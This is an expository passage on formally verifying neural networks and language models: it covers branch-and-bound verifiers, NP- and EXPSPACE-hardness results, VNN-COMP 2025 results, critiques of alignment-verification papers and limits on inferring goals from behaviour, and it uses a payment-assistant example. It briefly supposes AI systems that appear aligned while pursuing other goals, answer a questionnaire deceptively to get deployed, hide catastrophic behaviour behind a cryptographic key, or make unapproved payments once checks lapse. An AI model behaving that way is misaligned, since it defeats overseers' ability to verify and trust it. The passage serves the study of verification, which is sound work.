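The payment rule could be proved without examining the language model, because a gate stood between the model and the bank. Many requirements have no such gate. If a company uses a neural network to spot fraudulent invoices, or an aircraft uses one to warn of collisions, the property concerns the network's own answers, so the verifier has to reason about its weights. Such a network has a fixed size and runs for a fixed number of steps, so an algorithm can usually decide in principle whether the property holds, but doing so can take too long.

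### A network with two hidden units

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total, z. The most common function in verification research is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise.

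Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y is at most 1. It's true because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, but a verifier has to prove it from the weights alone.

Interval analysis, described in the previous section, takes the least computation. Both differences lie in [−1, 1], so h₁ and h₂ each lie in [0, 1], and y lies in [0, 2]. The verifier can't certify the network from this bound. Interval analysis treats the two units as independent, but y could reach 2 only if x₁ − x₂ were 1 and −1 at the same time.

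Splitting into cases recovers the connection. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. In each case the network is a linear formula, so its maximum is easy to find.

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of units. A ReLU is undecided if its input can be either positive or negative, and n undecided ReLUs can require 2ⁿ cases. At a thousand cases per second, checking every case would take 12 days for 30 undecided ReLUs and 35 years for 40. Many combinations are impossible (h₁ and h₂ can never both be active, for example), but the verifier still has to rule them out.

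A verifier can also split the input ranges. With two inputs, halving each range gives four small squares, and plain intervals are enough to prove y ≤ 1 on each. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

A better approach is to describe each ReLU by straight lines. Suppose that a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then its output h satisfies:

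h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

These lines form a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU. Replacing the graph with the triangle is called linear relaxation. It is an over-approximation because the triangle contains every real input-output pair and many that the ReLU cannot produce.

In the small network, let z = x₁ − x₂, so l = −1 and u = 1. The upper lines are h₁ ≤ (1 + z)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding them cancels z and gives y ≤ 1, so the relaxation proves the property without splitting.

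The relaxation doesn't always succeed. Suppose the network has another output, g = z − h₁ + h₂, which is always zero because h₁ − h₂ = z, and the verifier only has to prove g ≤ 0.1. At z = 0 the triangles allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1/2, so the relaxation can only establish g ≤ 1/2. The verifier can prove the tighter bound by splitting on h₁, which also decides h₂. If h₁ is active, z is positive, so h₁ = z, h₂ = 0 and g = 0. If h₁ is inactive, then h₁ = 0, h₂ = −z and again g = 0.

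Branch and bound repeats this procedure. The verifier computes a bound for the whole input region, and stops if the bound proves the property or if it finds an actual input that violates it. Otherwise it picks an undecided ReLU or an input to split, and does the same for each half. Splitting on ReLUs must eventually give an answer, because a network with every ReLU decided is linear. A good verifier computes bounds tight enough to close most branches early.

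Finding the best bound that all the triangles allow means solving a large optimization problem. Faster tools keep one line above and one line below each ReLU and pass these bounds through the network, which suits graphics processors. They can choose the slope α of the lower line, since h ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1. For g, a lower line for h₁ with slope 0 or 1 gives only g ≤ 1, but a slope of 1/2 gives g ≤ 1/2. The best tools now tune these slopes automatically. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observe that the leading verifiers seem to be converging on this kind of bound propagation combined with branch and bound.

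### Why ReLU networks are hard in the worst case

Even a cleverer method probably can't avoid the 2ⁿ cases for every network. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof assumes a network of finite size, exact arithmetic, and a property made of linear inequalities.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which the evidence for a yes can be checked quickly. Here the evidence is an input that breaks the property, and checking it means running the network once. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in this class, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that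 none exists. Proving that no input breaks the property is the same problem with yes and no swapped, which makes it coNP-complete.

The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle. In the satisfiability problem, a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit

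ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

outputs 0 if this clause is true and 1 if it is false. Let the first output of the network, y₁, be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so that it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. A network's inputs can also take values like 0.4, so a second output, y₂, adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables x. This sum is zero only when each variable is exactly 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that could quickly rule this out for any network could quickly recognize any formula without a solution.

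The 2025 competition included puzzles of this type, with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the formulas had solutions, and the organizers knew which ones, so they could check the verifiers for mistakes.

### What changes for transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens and use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. They are harder to verify in theory, mainly because their input can have any length. How much harder depends on how one idealizes the attention and the arithmetic.

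In *unique-hard attention*, each position scores the other positions and copies information from the one with the highest score. If several tie, it takes the leftmost or the rightmost. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied two questions about transformers with this kind of attention: whether a transformer accepts any input, and whether two transformers accept the same inputs. The first question can be used to check safety, by building a transformer that accepts exactly the inputs on which a system goes wrong. The system is safe if that transformer accepts nothing.

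Both questions are EXPSPACE-complete, meaning that they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Unlike the result for ReLU networks, this one rules out a fast general algorithm without relying on any unproven assumption. The difficulty comes from how much a small transformer can express. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a transformer whose size is polynomial in N can count to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10⁷⁷ for N = 8. The shortest input that such a transformer accepts can be about that long, so a verifier that tries inputs in order of length would not reach it in practice.

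Real language models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions instead of copying from one. If the arithmetic has unlimited precision, this average can encode an exact count over an input of any length, and verification becomes undecidable. Roughly, the input can list the steps of any program that works with counters, and the transformer can check the list by comparing counts.

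A fixed-precision transformer cannot keep exact counts without limit, because every number inside it has the same limited number of bits however long the input is. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that any such transformer is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads one symbol at a time. The question is therefore decidable, because an algorithm can build the automaton and check whether it ever reaches an accepting state. However, the automaton's size may be doubly exponential in the size of the transformer, and the EXPSPACE result still holds.

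Deployed models also have a context window, which limits the length of their input. Any violating prompt must fit in this window, and running the model on the prompt is enough to check it, so searching for one is again in NP. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) therefore treats NP-hardness, not undecidability, as the relevant barrier for language models with a fixed window and finite precision.

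### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, concludes from this kind of hardness that for any finite verification budget, there is a level of capability beyond which the required safety is impossible to achieve or verify. Yao reasons that more capable systems can do more damage, so society will tolerate fewer errors from them, but they are also harder to verify.

One theorem behind this conclusion is that deciding whether a system's error rate is at most ε is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that behaves unsafely exactly on the inputs that make the formula false. The system is therefore perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true, and checking whether a formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem.

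This is right for perfect safety. Yao also presents it as a result about realistic error tolerances, such as one in a million, but the proof establishes much less about those. It requires ε to be smaller than 2⁻ᵐ. Since there are 2ᵐ possible inputs, a tolerance that small doesn't allow even one unsafe input, so it is equivalent to requiring perfect safety. A tolerance of one in a million meets the condition only if m is 19 or less, and then there are at most 524,288 inputs, so a computer can try them all.

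For larger m, this proof doesn't cover a tolerance of one in a million, which about three million random tests without a failure could support. Deciding exactly which side of the threshold a system falls on may well be hard too, but showing that needs a different proof.

Yao argues that worst-case results matter even if they reveal little about typical cases, because a capable AI system will search for edge cases and exploit them. This is a good reason to demand a guarantee for every *input*, but coNP-completeness concerns the worst case over *networks*, and the developer chooses which network to submit to the verifier. The argument is stronger if the network itself may be hostile. Yao describes a system whose catastrophic behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that detecting this behaviour is as hard as breaking the cryptography. A sound verifier would still not certify that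 system, though it would be unable to explain what was wrong with it.

#### Do safe networks have measure zero?

Yao also claims that the robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume in the space of all possible weights. If this were true, choosing weights at random would produce a safe network with probability zero, and almost every small change to a safe network's weights would make it unsafe.

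The two-unit network is a counterexample. Suppose an output above 1.5 counts as unsafe. The original network's output never exceeds 1. If each of its six weights changes by up to 0.05 in either direction, the output still can't exceed about 1.21. So every network in a six-dimensional box with sides of length 0.1 is safe. The volume of this box is 0.1⁶, or one millionth, which is small but not zero.

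The last step of Yao's proof is wrong. Yao defines a safety margin that varies continuously with the weights, and argues that a small change can always push it below the required level. But if the margin starts strictly above that level, continuity implies that all sufficiently small changes leave it above. Even finding an unsafe network arbitrarily close to every safe one would not prove that the safe networks have measure zero, since the unsafe ones might take up a tiny share of the space.

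Yao's experiment also fits badly with the claim. Among 50,000 random linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability of at most 1%. Although these policies are simpler than ReLU networks and the criterion is looser than robust safety, a nonzero share is odd evidence for a theorem about sets of measure zero.

In a separate result, Yao concludes that at most 1 in 2^(2ᵐ) systems is perfectly safe, by counting all the functions on m bits and assuming that exactly one of them is safe. By the same count, a correct calculator would be extremely rare among all possible functions, but engineers build calculators easily because they don't pick functions at random.

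### What verifiers can do now

Worst-case theorems don't show how large a network people can verify in practice. The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which research groups run their verifiers on the same problems. The figures below are from 2025. VNN-COMP scheduled its next competition for July 2026.

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The time limits for one set of problems can add up to at most six hours. Seven tools competed in 2025, and the winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. It solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving 1,493 properties and refuting 1,082. Its results on three sets of problems give an idea of the range:

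| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |

ACAS Xu has been a standard test since the Reluplex paper. Its networks take five numbers about the positions and movements of aircraft and recommend a turn. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so a naive case split could involve 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 some of the verification problems took days and others did not finish. Three tools now solve each of the 186 problems within two minutes, although such problems are still NP-complete in general.

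In the image problems, a tool must determine whether the network keeps the same answer when the pixels of one image change slightly, a property called local robustness. A successful proof covers infinitely many images, but all of them look almost identical to the original. The competition left out cases that a basic method could already prove, so the 71 unsolved problems make the tools look somewhat worse than they would on randomly chosen images.

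How hard a network is to verify depends on its inputs as well as its size. Three tools solved every problem about image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters. Those networks had five inputs, and each property restricted the inputs to small ranges. With few inputs, a proof can also cover much more than the neighbourhood of an example. Another 12 problems tested whether controllers for systems with two to six state variables met a safety condition throughout a bounded state space. α,β-CROWN settled all 12, proving that the condition held in six and refuting it in the other six.

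The competition's extended track also included image transformers, which the organizers had to shrink first. These transformers had two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the properties to be verified for VGG16 allowed changes to a single pixel, while others allowed changes to all 150,528 input values.

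#### When verifiers get it wrong

Some properties reported as proved in the competition were false. One tool, SobolBox, looks for violations by sampling and reports a property as proved if it finds none. Its author acknowledges that this method is unsound. Under the main scoring rules, SobolBox had 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, while NeuralSAT, which came second overall, had five.

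On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems, far more than any other tool. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 problems must have received both verdicts. NNV's methods include one that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. Under a second set of rules, which allowed for small rounding differences, the organizers marked 19 of NNV's answers across the main track as incorrect.

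A proof over the real numbers may not hold for the floating-point arithmetic that computers use. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another.

Most of these verdicts also come without a certificate, meaning a proof that someone else can check, because the competition doesn't yet require tools to produce one. Kaulen and colleagues list this requirement as a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone who relies on a positive verdict has to trust large and complicated software.

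### Proofs about small transformers

One can work with a program that behaves like a transformer instead of verifying the transformer's weights directly. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this with C-RASP, a small programming language that expresses the kinds of things transformers can compute. A C-RASP program reads a sequence and can count how many earlier positions meet some condition.

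One of their examples recognizes balanced brackets. It counts the opening and closing brackets so far and records a violation if the closing ones are ever ahead. At the end it accepts the sequence if there was no violation and the two counts are equal. With an approval in place of each opening bracket and a payment in place of each closing one, the same violation test would detect when payments outnumber approvals. (It would not check that each payment has its own approval.)

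Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has powerful verification tools. In Lustre, each count is its previous value plus 0 or 1, which suits proofs by induction over sequences of any length. The tools can then check whether two programs accept the same sequences, or whether a program accepts any sequence at all. No algorithm can answer these questions for every C-RASP program, but on the benchmarks, finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

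The guarantee applies to the program and does not carry over to a transformer trained for the same task. Jiang and colleagues learn their programs directly from examples of correct and incorrect sequences. Existing methods for translating transformers into such programs work only for a special, idealized class of transformers. To use the guarantee, a company would have to deploy the program itself, which may be a good idea for simple tasks.

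Earlier work tried to prove things about trained networks using mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. For lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possibilities, so a computer can establish a model's accuracy exactly by trying them all. The researchers investigated whether understanding the model's algorithm allows a shorter proof.

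Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, and a more faithful understanding of the model led to better guarantees. The main obstacle was apparently patternless noise in the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of each piece of noise, and these allowances add up even if the real effects mostly cancel.

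Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method later in 2024 to networks that learned to combine pairs of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. The task has only 14,400 pairs, which are easy to check by brute force, so the speedup matters less than the evidence that an explanation of a network can be precise enough to support a proof. A proof of 95% accuracy would also be no use for the payment rule, which allows no exceptions.

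### The distance to frontier models

GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025, has about a trillion. That is more than 7,000 times the size of VGG16, about 260,000 times the size of the competition's largest CIFAR-100 network, and 13 million times the size of its largest image transformer.

Specifying what to verify may be a larger part of the gap than the number of parameters. The competition's image properties take one line to write: the network must give the same answer for every image within a set distance of a given one. Nobody has a comparable formula for "does not help a fraudster", and no obvious measure of distance between prompts separates harmless changes from important ones. Changing a pixel's brightness by 1/255 doesn't change what a picture shows, but adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning.

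The safeNLP problems, which use sentence classifiers, are the closest the competition comes to verifying a safety property of a chatbot. One classifier recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The developers took each relevant sentence, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn all of them into lists of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box containing those lists. The property to be verified is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

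The proof therefore does not cover the language model. If a user's phrasing of the question falls outside every box, the proof does not apply. The networks tested each have a single hidden layer of 128 units, and even for these, 60% of the properties were false. These networks could still be useful as filters in front of a larger system, as the developers suggest.

Developers can currently support claims about a frontier model's overall behaviour with test results and with the qualitative justifications that *The Singapore Consensus* also counts as verification. AI systems that write proofs about ordinary code may help verify the software around the model, but a proof about the weights still requires some regularity in them.

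### Agarwal's trilemma

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal argues that the gap is permanent because no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable (running in time polynomial in the size of the system) all at once. A procedure can have any two of these properties. Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Bound propagation is sound and fast but incomplete. Scoring systems by a proxy, such as the training reward, is fast and can pass every good system, but it also passes some bad ones.

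The first version of the paper named the three properties soundness, generality and tractability, and included a further barrier concerning internal representations. The revised version of May 2026 drops that barrier and replaces generality with completeness. This is an improvement, because "generality" ran together two different demands:

- The certificate covers every possible input.
- The verifier certifies every system that meets the specification.

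The revision doesn't fully separate them. Its definition of completeness still includes a certificate valid for all inputs, and Agarwal describes the sound and fast option as covering only a limited region of inputs.

But a verifier can be sound and fast and cover all inputs if it is allowed to reject some good systems. Suppose the rule is that a network's output must never exceed 1, for any real-valued inputs whatsoever. Add one final layer to the network:

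y′ = 1 − ReLU(1 − y)

A ReLU is never negative, so y′ can't exceed 1. A verifier can therefore check only for this final layer and reject any network without it. This verifier is sound, takes almost no time even for a trillion parameters, and issues a certificate that covers infinitely many inputs. It is also badly incomplete, since it rejects networks that stay within the bound without this layer, such as one that always outputs 0. The trilemma allows this verifier, although Agarwal's explanation that finite evidence can't certify a property over an unbounded domain suggests otherwise.

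The trilemma's claim about sound and complete verifiers rests on the hardness results for ReLU networks and on Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems, and it is as solid as those results. The claim about sound and fast verifiers has a problem. Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and that some misaligned system will behave identically to an aligned one on all of them. This is a good argument about testing, but the paper defines a verifier as something that receives the system itself, so a verifier may be able to read the weights as well as observe outputs.

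Agarwal's own running example shows the difference. A classifier outputs 1 for inputs above some threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06, because both classifiers output 1 every time. A verifier that reads θ needs one comparison, and it is then sound, complete and fast. (Even without reading θ, a single query at 0.05 settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly.)

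Agarwal claims that this second barrier would survive even if P = NP, that is, if every problem in NP had a fast algorithm. This is true for a tester without access to the weights, but a verifier with the weights could use such an algorithm to decide linear properties of ReLU networks over bounded regions, soundly and completely.

An experiment in the paper has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square, then tried to prove this with intervals for parts of the square of different sizes. The proof succeeded for up to 49% of the area and failed from 64% upwards. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the same thing happened with the two-unit network, where intervals failed on the whole square and succeeded on each quarter of it. The trained network also scored 95% on a grid of test points, so the property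 may be false somewhere, in which case no verifier should have certified it.

Agarwal's practical advice holds up better than the theorem about fast verifiers. A developer who claims that a system is safe should specify which of the three properties the evidence lacks, which inputs it covers and what it leaves out. It would also help to know how many useful networks an incomplete verifier rejects. Developers have some control over this through training. One set of competition problems had networks whose training objective included interval bounds, which were intended to make the networks more robust and easier to verify.

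## Whether the specification describes outputs, consequences or goals

The verifiers in VNN-COMP prove limits on the numbers a network outputs. People who ask whether an AI system has the right values usually want to know something else, such as what the system will cause in the world or what it is trying to achieve. So "this system meets a specification of its values" can be a claim about outputs, consequences or goals, and a verifier needs different information to check each.

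### The payment rule in three forms

As a condition on outputs, the payment rule forbids the assistant to output an order for more than 1,000 pounds unless its input already contains an approval of that order. Such conditions have the form:

∀x ∈ D: φ(x, f(x))

Here x is everything the assistant has received so far, f(x) is its next output, and D is the set of inputs that the proof covers. The verifier needs the system, the formula φ and D. The proof about the payment gate is of this kind, and its D contains every possible input.

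As a condition on consequences, the rule might be that no more than 1,000 pounds leaves the company's account in one transaction unless a manager has agreed. An assistant could satisfy the first version but violate this one by emailing the company's bank details to a supplier, who then collects 4,000 pounds by direct debit. The assistant never ordered a payment, so the gate had nothing to block. To exclude this, the verifier also needs an environment model of how suppliers and banks respond to the assistant's messages.

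As a condition on goals, the rule is that the assistant is trying to pay only what the company has agreed to pay. Conditions on outputs and consequences both sort runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so they fit the usual formula for a certificate, in which every run must satisfy φ. A condition on goals is about the system itself, so before a verifier can check it, somebody has to define which goal, if any, a network with given weights has.

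Specifying goals is attractive because no environment model includes everything. An assistant that wanted to respect the company's decisions might refuse to send out the bank details even if nobody had thought to forbid it. Developers also worry about systems that only appear aligned. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system with misaligned goals could behave well whenever doing so serves those goals.

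### Why behaviour does not determine the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that you can't work out what a system is trying to do from its behavior alone, without further assumptions. They were interested in machines that learn human preferences, but their proof applies to any agent.

They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each state. An observer sees only the policy, p(R) = π. Now let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then:

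(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Suppose two AI assistants each receive an unapproved invoice. The first scores paying it at −1 and holding it at 0, and picks the action with the highest score. The second scores paying it at +1 and holding it at 0, and picks the action with the lowest score. Both hold the invoice. If the second assistant's scores are the negative of the first's in every other situation too, they will always make the same choices, even though the second's reward function scores paying unapproved invoices above holding them.

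Any reward function is compatible with any policy π, because the planner might ignore the reward and follow π. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, (p, R) and (−p, −R) are about equally simple, because turning one into the other takes little more than two minus signs. Some useless descriptions are among the simplest, such as one in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else.

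Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the description people would find reasonable is more complicated than these, because it has to record exactly where the agent is biased or makes mistakes. To choose it, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply them, because the theorem holds even for an observer who knows the policy perfectly.

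The two invoice assistants behave identically, so the company has no practical reason to care which one it has. The ambiguity becomes dangerous when people use the reward function but ignore what the system does with it. A proof that a network contains the reward function R is of little use without a proof that the rest of the network maximizes R. A machine that inferred −R from someone's behaviour and then maximized it could do enormous harm.

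### Reward functions that share an optimal policy

Even if the observer knows that the planner always finds the best policy for its reward function, many reward functions produce the same behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identify which ones. Both papers model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a discount rate γ that gives later rewards less weight.

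Potential shaping is one way to change the rewards without changing the behaviour. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ = 0.9, the state "invoice checked" has Φ = 10, and every other state has Φ = 0. The assistant gets 9 extra points for checking an invoice and loses 10 when it moves on. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the two cancel. Someone who read this reward function might think checking invoices was one of the assistant's goals, but the bonus never affects what it does.

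Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes:

- potential shaping
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward

If only the best policies have to match, the rewards can vary even more. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards for inferior actions can then be lowered by any amount. For example, if one assistant scores an unapproved payment at −1, another scores it at −1,000, and both score waiting at 0, both will wait. If a supplier then offers a discount worth 5 points for immediate payment, the first assistant will pay without approval and the second will still wait.

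Reward functions that give each action the same average reward can also lead to different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose the bank stops half of all unapproved payments for review. One assistant gets −1 for an unapproved payment whether or not the bank stops it. Another gets −101 if the bank stops the payment and +99 if the money goes through, which also averages −1. Both get 0 for holding the invoice, so they hold it. But if the bank ends its reviews, the second assistant gets +99 for each unapproved payment and starts making them.

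Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probabilities of an action's results change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly may give that action any expected reward. The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself. Watching an optimal agent in many environments would reduce this ambiguity, but it would not necessarily remove the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because their observer doesn't know the planner.

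### A finite test for alignment

Under strong enough assumptions, a short questionnaire can determine whether an agent is aligned. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) calls a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function from any starting state. This is a condition on consequences, and the robot's own reward function is used only to check whether it holds.

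Brown and colleagues assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward function. They also assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features, so that R(s) = w · φ(s) for the human and R′(s) = w′ · φ(s) for the robot, where φ(s) now stands for the list of features of state s. The tester knows w and the environment. For any action, the tester can therefore calculate the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes that action and then follows a policy that is optimal for the human. Write F(s, a) for this list of totals. The robot passes if

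w′ · (F(s, a) − F(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal for the human there, and every action b that isn't. With finitely many states and actions, this is a finite list of inequalities. Brown and colleagues prove that any rational robot that satisfies all of them is exactly aligned.

For a payment assistant, take two features: the number of invoices it pays, and the number of those that lack approval. Let the company's weights be 1 and −10. Paying an approved invoice gives the features (1, 0), paying an unapproved one gives (1, 1), and holding either gives (0, 0). The company wants the assistant to pay the approved invoice and hold the unapproved one, so the inequalities are:

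w₁′ > 0
−w₁′ − w₂′ > 0

The tester can check them by asking whether the assistant would rather pay or hold an approved invoice, and whether it would rather pay or hold an unapproved one. An assistant with weights 2 and −3 passes, although its weights differ from the company's. An assistant with weights 1 and −0.5 fails, because it values an unapproved payment at half a point.

These two questions also cover batches of any size. Suppose one way of handling a batch wrongly holds i approved invoices and wrongly pays j unapproved ones. The assistant's own scoring gives it i × w₁′ + j × (−w₁′ − w₂′) fewer points than the correct way. If both inequalities hold, this difference is positive whenever there is at least one mistake. The tester therefore needs only two questions even for a batch of 30 invoices, which allows more than a billion combinations of payments.

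Brown and colleagues likewise needed two questions to test a robot that must reach a goal on an island without entering the water. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to walking further, and the other that it prefers walking on land to walking in water. They also tried approximate tests in a driving simulation, where the tester learns the human's values from choices between pairs of trajectories. With simulated humans, the best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot, a test based on real people's choices was 72% accurate.

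The assumption about features is easy to break. Suppose the assistant has weights of 1 and −10 like the company, but also gives a weight of 20 to payments to one supplier. It answers both questions correctly as long as they concern other suppliers. But an unapproved payment to that supplier is worth 1 − 10 + 20 = 11 points, so the assistant makes one whenever it can. Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption. They point out that a neural network could learn the features, which would allow for much more complicated values. But the tester would then have to know that the robot uses the same learned features, which is not obviously easier than knowing its values.

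If a robot might not be rational, no finite number of observed actions is enough for exact verification. Brown and colleagues prove this with a robot that acts at random, which could pass any finite test by luck.

The questionnaire also works only if the answers are truthful. A capable assistant that wanted the company to deploy it could work out the expected answers and give them. Another theorem by Brown and colleagues covers infinitely many environments with just two queries, but it requires the tester to be able to build any test environment and learn the robot's entire policy in it. Nobody has that kind of access to a language model's behaviour.

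### Agarwal's argument from rearranged neurons

If actions and answers are unreliable evidence of goals, a verifier might look for the goal inside the network. Agarwal's *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (2026), the first version of *No Certificate for Alignment*, contains an argument, since dropped, that this fails too:

1. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the internal activations but none of the outputs.
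2. Alignment depends on a network's internal structure. Some pairs of networks therefore give the same output on every input, although one is aligned and the other is not.
3. A sound verifier must give both networks in such a pair the same verdict, because a certificate is about what a system computes.
4. The verifier therefore either certifies a misaligned network or rejects an aligned one, so it cannot be both sound and complete.

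Premise 1 is correct. In the network with output y = h₁ + h₂, swapping the two hidden units does not change y. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orderings, all of which produce the same outputs.

The trouble starts with premise 2. Agarwal defends it by arguing that an aligned system must behave well in conditions that differ from its training, and that internal structure determines how it behaves there. But new conditions reach a network as inputs. Two networks that agree on every input also agree on those inputs, so they will behave alike after deployment, however strange the conditions are. (They may react differently if someone later retrains or edits them, but that is not the argument Agarwal makes.)

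Most of the evidence that Agarwal cites concerns networks that agree only on the training data. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. The agents learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. During training, nobody could have distinguished such an agent from one that was trying to reach the coin. But the two agents behave differently when the coin is somewhere else, so they never agreed on all inputs.

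Agarwal also cites research showing that networks can compute the same outputs by different causal steps. But a difference in the steps doesn't affect the company's bank account if every output is the same.

Premises 2 and 3 also cannot both be true. If alignment depends only on what a system computes, two networks that compute the same thing are equally aligned, so premise 2 is false. If alignment also depends on something else, premise 3 is false, and a verifier that reads the weights could soundly certify the aligned network and reject a misaligned one that computes the same thing. Agarwal's theorem requires alignment to be a semantic property and also to be able to change when somebody rearranges the hidden units, but no property meets both conditions.

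The remaining argument is against relying on tests, and it does not apply to a proof that covers all inputs. If the specification required an agent to reach the coin on every possible level, a sound verifier would reject the agent that runs to the end of the level, without having to determine the agent's goal.

### What a formal definition of a goal would need

For some programs, defining the goal is easy. Suppose an agent consists of a table of scores the company wrote and a search procedure that always picks the action with the highest score. A verifier can read the table and prove that the procedure works. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because "contains this table and this search procedure" is a property of how the program is written. Trained networks are harder because they have no labelled table, and there may be nothing in the weights that corresponds to one.

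Agarwal suggests that interpretability researchers look for a map from a network's weights to a description of what they represent. Rearranging the hidden units must not change the description, and any two systems that differ in alignment must have different descriptions. If rearranging the units could change a system's alignment, as Agarwal assumes, no map could satisfy both conditions. If alignment depends only on what a system computes, a trivial map satisfies both by assigning each network the function it computes, but this map contains no information about goals that wasn't already in the behaviour.

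A useful definition would have to cover the planner as well as the reward function, since otherwise a system that minimizes −R would appear to want the opposite of what it brings about. It would also need a theorem that connects goals with behaviour, perhaps like this:

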